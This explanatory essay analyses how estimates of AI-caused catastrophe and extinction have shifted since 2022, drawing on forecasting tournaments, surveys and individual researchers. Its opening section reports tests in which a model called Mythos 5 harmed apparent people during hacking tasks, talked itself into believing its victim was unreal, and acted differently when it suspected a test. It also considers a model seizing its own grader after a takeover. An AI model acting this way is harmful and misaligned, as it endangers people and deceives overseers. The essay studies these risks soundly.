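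The run included no safety training, so reinforcement learning might not have the same effect on a model whose developers were also trying to teach it good values. But the run shows how a model could learn to treat people well only because a grader rewards it. If such a model ever controlled its own grader, it would no longer need to please people and would have no other reason to keep them alive.

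AISI's researchers suspect that training made Mythos 5's reasoning worse in a similar way, by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic's records give this only limited support. The company found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common over time, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding them.

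### How much care the failures rule out

All of these failures are compatible with slight care. In most of the scenarios, a model that spared the person had to give up most or all of what it was trying to achieve. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to a model, harming an outsider counts against it with weight *w*, and the model gives a probability *p* that the outsider is real. If it has no other way to finish, it holds back only when

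*p* × *w* > 1.

A model with a *w* of 0.9 would attack every time, even if it were certain that its victim was real, and in these tests it would look the same as a model with a *w* of zero. A ruling AI that could keep humanity alive for a billionth of its resources would face a much lower bar:

*p* × *w* > 0.000000001.

If *w* were one millionth, *p* would only have to exceed 1 in 1,000.

Someone who shares Christiano's view can therefore read these results as evidence of imperfect care that might be enough. Mythos 5 stopped once it could no longer doubt that its victim was real, and most newer models in AISI's comparison gave scope or harm as their main reason for holding back. The motive for biased reasoning would also be weaker after a takeover. Mythos 5 had to decide that its victim was not real in order to finish its task, but an AI that could spare people and lose almost nothing would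 have little reason to reach that conclusion.

This reading is weakest for an AI in a hurry or a race, which might lose a great deal by sparing people. Mythos 5 lowered *p* under fairly mild pressure. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then cut that to 1–2% or less when a researcher asked why it was continuing anyway. An AI that adjusts its beliefs in this way could still sincerely care about people while acting as if there were no people to harm.

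Someone who shares MIRI's view can interpret this evidence as surface behaviour rather than care. The models' restraint varied with the position of a sentence, the wording of a question and whether they suspected a test, as one would expect of habits learned for particular situations. A superintelligence would meet situations further from its training and have many more ways around any rule it had learned. Better average behaviour may not help much if the remaining failures become more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up in more dangerous places.

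But Anthropic found that the models in these incidents were too determined to do what somebody had asked. That is different from pursuing a secret goal, so the incidents do not show that the models' apparent values hide unrelated ones. A superintelligence that had taken power might have no assigned task, so it might not show either the recklessness or the obedience seen in these tests.

The attack rates cannot be converted into a probability of human survival. Mythos 5's 60% is its attack rate in one set of hacking exercises with the safeguards off. Even if the model were a superintelligence, that rate would not be its chance of killing people. Opus 5.5's 0% comes from 300 runs in which it may have suspected it was being tested. Extrapolating the trend is no more reliable, because the rates are falling for one company and rising for another.

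A closer test of slight care for people would give a model two ways to reach the same result, one harmful and the other harmless but slightly slower. Testers would then lengthen the delay until the model chose the harmful one, which would show how much delay it would accept to avoid hurting someone. However, people could still switch the model off, and it might know that, which could affect its choices.

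## How the estimates have changed

Since 2022, people have revised their estimates of AI risk for four reasons. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. Some people have changed their minds about what a powerful AI would want, and some about who would control it. Others have changed how they calculate or word an estimate, which can change the number a lot even when their beliefs about AI barely change. Few people have estimated the risks of both partial catastrophe and extinction more than once, so we often know how someone's estimate of one risk changed but not whether their estimate of the other did.

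### Who controls AI

In June 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told AFP that AI's existential threats might be "overblown" (The Star, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). By May 2025 he was treating catastrophe and extinction separately. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalled that at the time of a podcast debate that month, catastrophe had seemed likely to him but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely".

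Like the RAND team, he thought people were too resourceful, varied and widely spread for AI to kill them all. He expected most of the harm to come from humans misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons at home. He thought somebody could eventually stop such attacks, perhaps after great damage.

In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", mainly because of Elon Musk. At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. The company then struggled to stop Grok from producing antisemitic and violent text. It had blamed an earlier episode on a few small changes, and Marcus inferred that it was aligning its models by trial and error. Musk also had followers, political influence and plans for tens of billions of robots, and he faced almost no regulation. Marcus feared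 that somebody so powerful and reckless could accidentally release an AI that nobody could control.

Marcus revised his estimate because of the people in charge of AI, and his view of human resilience didn't change. He still cited humanity's diversity as a reason for hope, and put the chance of Musk getting a billion robots within the decade near zero. His new reasons better support a higher estimate of catastrophe than a higher estimate of extinction. A badly run company with a robot army could kill a great many people, but Marcus didn't explain how it would kill everyone.

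In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), Marcus rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. He expects superintelligence eventually, but argued that even a superintelligence with a motive to kill would need a way to kill everyone, and that people who predict extinction have never explained well how it could do so. He also argued that a decade of such predictions had mostly made AI companies richer and more powerful. These arguments do not contradict the 3% estimate, which had no deadline.

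### What AIs might want

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates have mostly fallen, and the reasons he gave were largely about AI motives. In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%. He thought two-thirds of those takeovers would kill everyone, so the chance of extinction given a takeover was about 33%. When another commenter asked why the 50% was so high, he lowered it to about a third. He later edited his original comment, without dating the edit, to give about a 20% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

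Greenblatt based these figures on the chance that AIs would be slightly kind, or would spare people as part of a trade with distant parties. He first wrote that a war between AIs and humans was unlikely to kill more than 99% of people, then corrected "unlikely" to "unclear".

Unusually, the edit gives separate figures for mass death and near-extinction. If a takeover has a 40% chance of killing most people and a 20% chance of killing more than 99%, half of the takeovers that kill most people leave at least 80 million alive.

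In his 2025 breakdown, Greenblatt put extinction after a takeover at 25%, compared with the 13% implied by his earlier figures (two-thirds of 20%). He had also changed what counted as death, so it is hard to tell whether he had become more pessimistic about extinction. In the earlier comment, he did not count people as dead if an AI preserved their brains and later revived them. In the 2025 notes, he counted anyone copied against their considered wishes as dead.

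Tim Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, also reconsidered an argument about motives. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants, and he thought it far from clear that AI had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), Gowers called his old objections "layer-1 arguments", meaning those that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. One reply is that a system can persistently pursue a goal, and do harm in the process, whether or not it wants anything as a person does.

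Gowers began to rethink the question because of Jacob Tsimerman, who had worked with Critch on the classification of omnicidal futures. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026, immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety, and invited Gowers onto the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had worried more about climate change, and had avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He then learned the details of the Hugging Face break-in, some of which disturbed him, and read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within a day.

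He said he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. His account is evidence that some common arguments against expecting extinction look weaker once a careful reader studies them, but it does not show that the risk itself has grown.

Over three years, the economics writer Noah Smith became much more worried about AI that would kill people, but he stayed fairly relaxed about loss of control. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* describes a future in which AIs run civilisation and look after a "now-mostly-useless humanity" as wistful but not terrifying.

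### Faster progress and the forecasters

The best separate figures for catastrophe and extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters who took part worked in teams, wrote out the reasoning behind their forecasts and could win money for persuading others. The tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10% of humanity dying within five years and defined "extinction" as a population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive it. The table shows the median forecasts for AI that the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar reported.

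| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimates for 2100 are about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. Both groups thought later disasters would be more likely to kill nearly everyone. Extinction's share of the risk of catastrophe rises from about 6% by 2030 to 25% by 2100 in the experts' estimates, and from 1% to 18% in the superforecasters'. This fits the argument that weak AIs would leave many survivors but strong ones might not.

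Few participants changed their minds after arguing with each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Several wrote afterwards that the work was slow and tiring, and one thought written comments were a poor way to settle such complicated disagreements.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* used a broad definition of existential catastrophe that included large falls in population and very low reported well-being as well as extinction. The researchers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the worried and 1% among the sceptics, so the two groups disagreed about more than the definition.

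After the tournament, the researchers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters still thought that humanity would almost certainly survive, which suggests that the two groups did not differ mainly over how soon powerful AI would arrive.

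AI progressed faster than either group expected. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions settled so far. Individuals who made better short-term forecasts also didn't hold any particular view of long-term risk. The faster progress is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show which group is right about what such an AI would do.

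A newer panel shows how much the pace of AI progress affects experts' estimates of catastrophic risk. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts to imagine two worlds in 2030. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as in 2022.

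| Pace of progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts' figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular pace. The panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Still, these figures show little sign that four years of rapid progress made experts as a group expect more deaths.

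Surveys of AI researchers show something similar. In 2022 and 2023, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% both times, and the mean barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. Many seem to have come to expect AI much sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

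In 2023 some respondents answered a version of the question limited to the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 14.4%. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so none of these figures measures how likely researchers think extinction is. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

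### Changes in method and wording

Liam Robins, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a p(doom) from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, mostly by changing the calculation. Robins first estimates the risk by multiplying the chances of several claims about AI, and this "inside view" rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%. The earlier calculation then cut the result by more than a factor of ten to allow for other considerations, including failed predictions of the end of the world. Robins decided that most of these cuts were mistakes, and in 2026 gave the inside view a weight of 40% and superforecasters' 0.88% a weight of 60%:

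0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%.

Under the old method, the new inside view would have given about 4%, so nearly all of the rise came from the change in method. The calculation also mixes two outcomes, the death of at least 10% of humanity by 2050 (the superforecasters' figure) and doom (Robins's own). The tournament's superforecasters had given 0.73% for a catastrophe by 2050, so that group's estimate had hardly changed.

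The way researchers ask a question can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before. Until somebody tests this on experts, small differences between surveys deserve little weight.

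A study that uses a lower threshold for catastrophe can make experts seem more alarmed than before. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The forecasting panel's estimate was 1% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that killed more than 800 million people. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT study's threshold was more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

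Estimates can also change meaning as people repeat them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe over about a century, including a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves survivors. A reader who compared the paper's version with a newer estimate of extinction could mistake this difference in definition for a fall in the estimated risk.

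Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median in the 40–60% range before the event, on a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Most of the gap between that and 5% probably reflects who chose to attend, a change in the wording and the time between the surveys, so the gap doesn't show that opinion has shifted tenfold.

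### The public debate of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans, and personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger also believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

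Hubinger's figure is clearer than most because it is for extinction, has a time limit, and is not conditional on a takeover. But without an earlier figure from Hubinger for the same outcome, it is not evidence that Hubinger had become more worried. Axios pointed out that other well-known people in AI had given similar numbers for years, and that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This time, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people heard such a number for the first time.

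Axios soon grouped estimates of different outcomes together, listing Hubinger's estimate beside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Musk's figure of up to 20% for "the risk", and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly".

Sceptics attacked the source of the warnings as well as the numbers. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry had imposed. Marcus accepted that people at the companies really held these fears, citing Hubinger's post as evidence, but doubted that technical experts knew much about how wars work or how a whole species might die. Companies can profit from fear while their employees sincerely feel it, and neither fact shows how likely extinction is. Marcus's objection is more useful because it points to a missing step in the argument.

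### Has the gap narrowed?

The table gathers the main estimates. "No" in the last column means that the figure includes the chance that no AI takeover happens.

| Holder | Date | Exact outcome | Time frame | Estimate | Conditional on takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% | No |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% | No |
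| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% | No |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% | No |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% (median) | No |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | AI kills over 99% of people | None given | 50%, then about a third | Yes |
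| Greenblatt | Undated edit | AI kills over 99% of people | None given | 20% | Yes |
| Greenblatt | Undated edit | AI kills over 50% of people | None given | 40% | Yes |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Everyone dead, on a broad definition of death | Within 300 years of takeover | 25% | Yes |
| Marcus | May 2025 | Extinction | None given | "Vanishingly unlikely" | No |
| Marcus | July 2025 | Doom, apparently meaning extinction | None given | About 3% | No |
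| Forecasting panel experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | No |

Marcus's estimates of the chances of catastrophe and extinction have moved slightly closer together. He already thought catastrophe was likely, and he raised his estimate for extinction from almost nothing to about 3%. Greenblatt greatly lowered his estimate for near-extinction between 2023 and his later edit, but he gave no figure in his first comment for a takeover that kills half of humanity, so we can't tell whether the gap between his estimates changed.

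Metaculus estimates have moved in different directions. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar compared the tournament with other forecasts, they listed Metaculus at 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 and at 1.9% for extinction by AI. By March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Metaculus users put extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Their estimate for extinction by AI may therefore have risen by about half, though adding "near-extinction" could explain some of the increase. However, the older Metaculus estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people has fallen.

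The 2026 expert panel's published results include no estimate for extinction. If its experts thought, like those in 2022, that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, their 10% estimate for catastrophe under rapid progress would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100 in that scenario. But that share might have changed since 2022, and finding out would require asking experts about both catastrophe and extinction again.

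The estimates differ between people by much more than any of these changes over time. Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is higher than the panel's median probability of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, even if AI progress is rapid.
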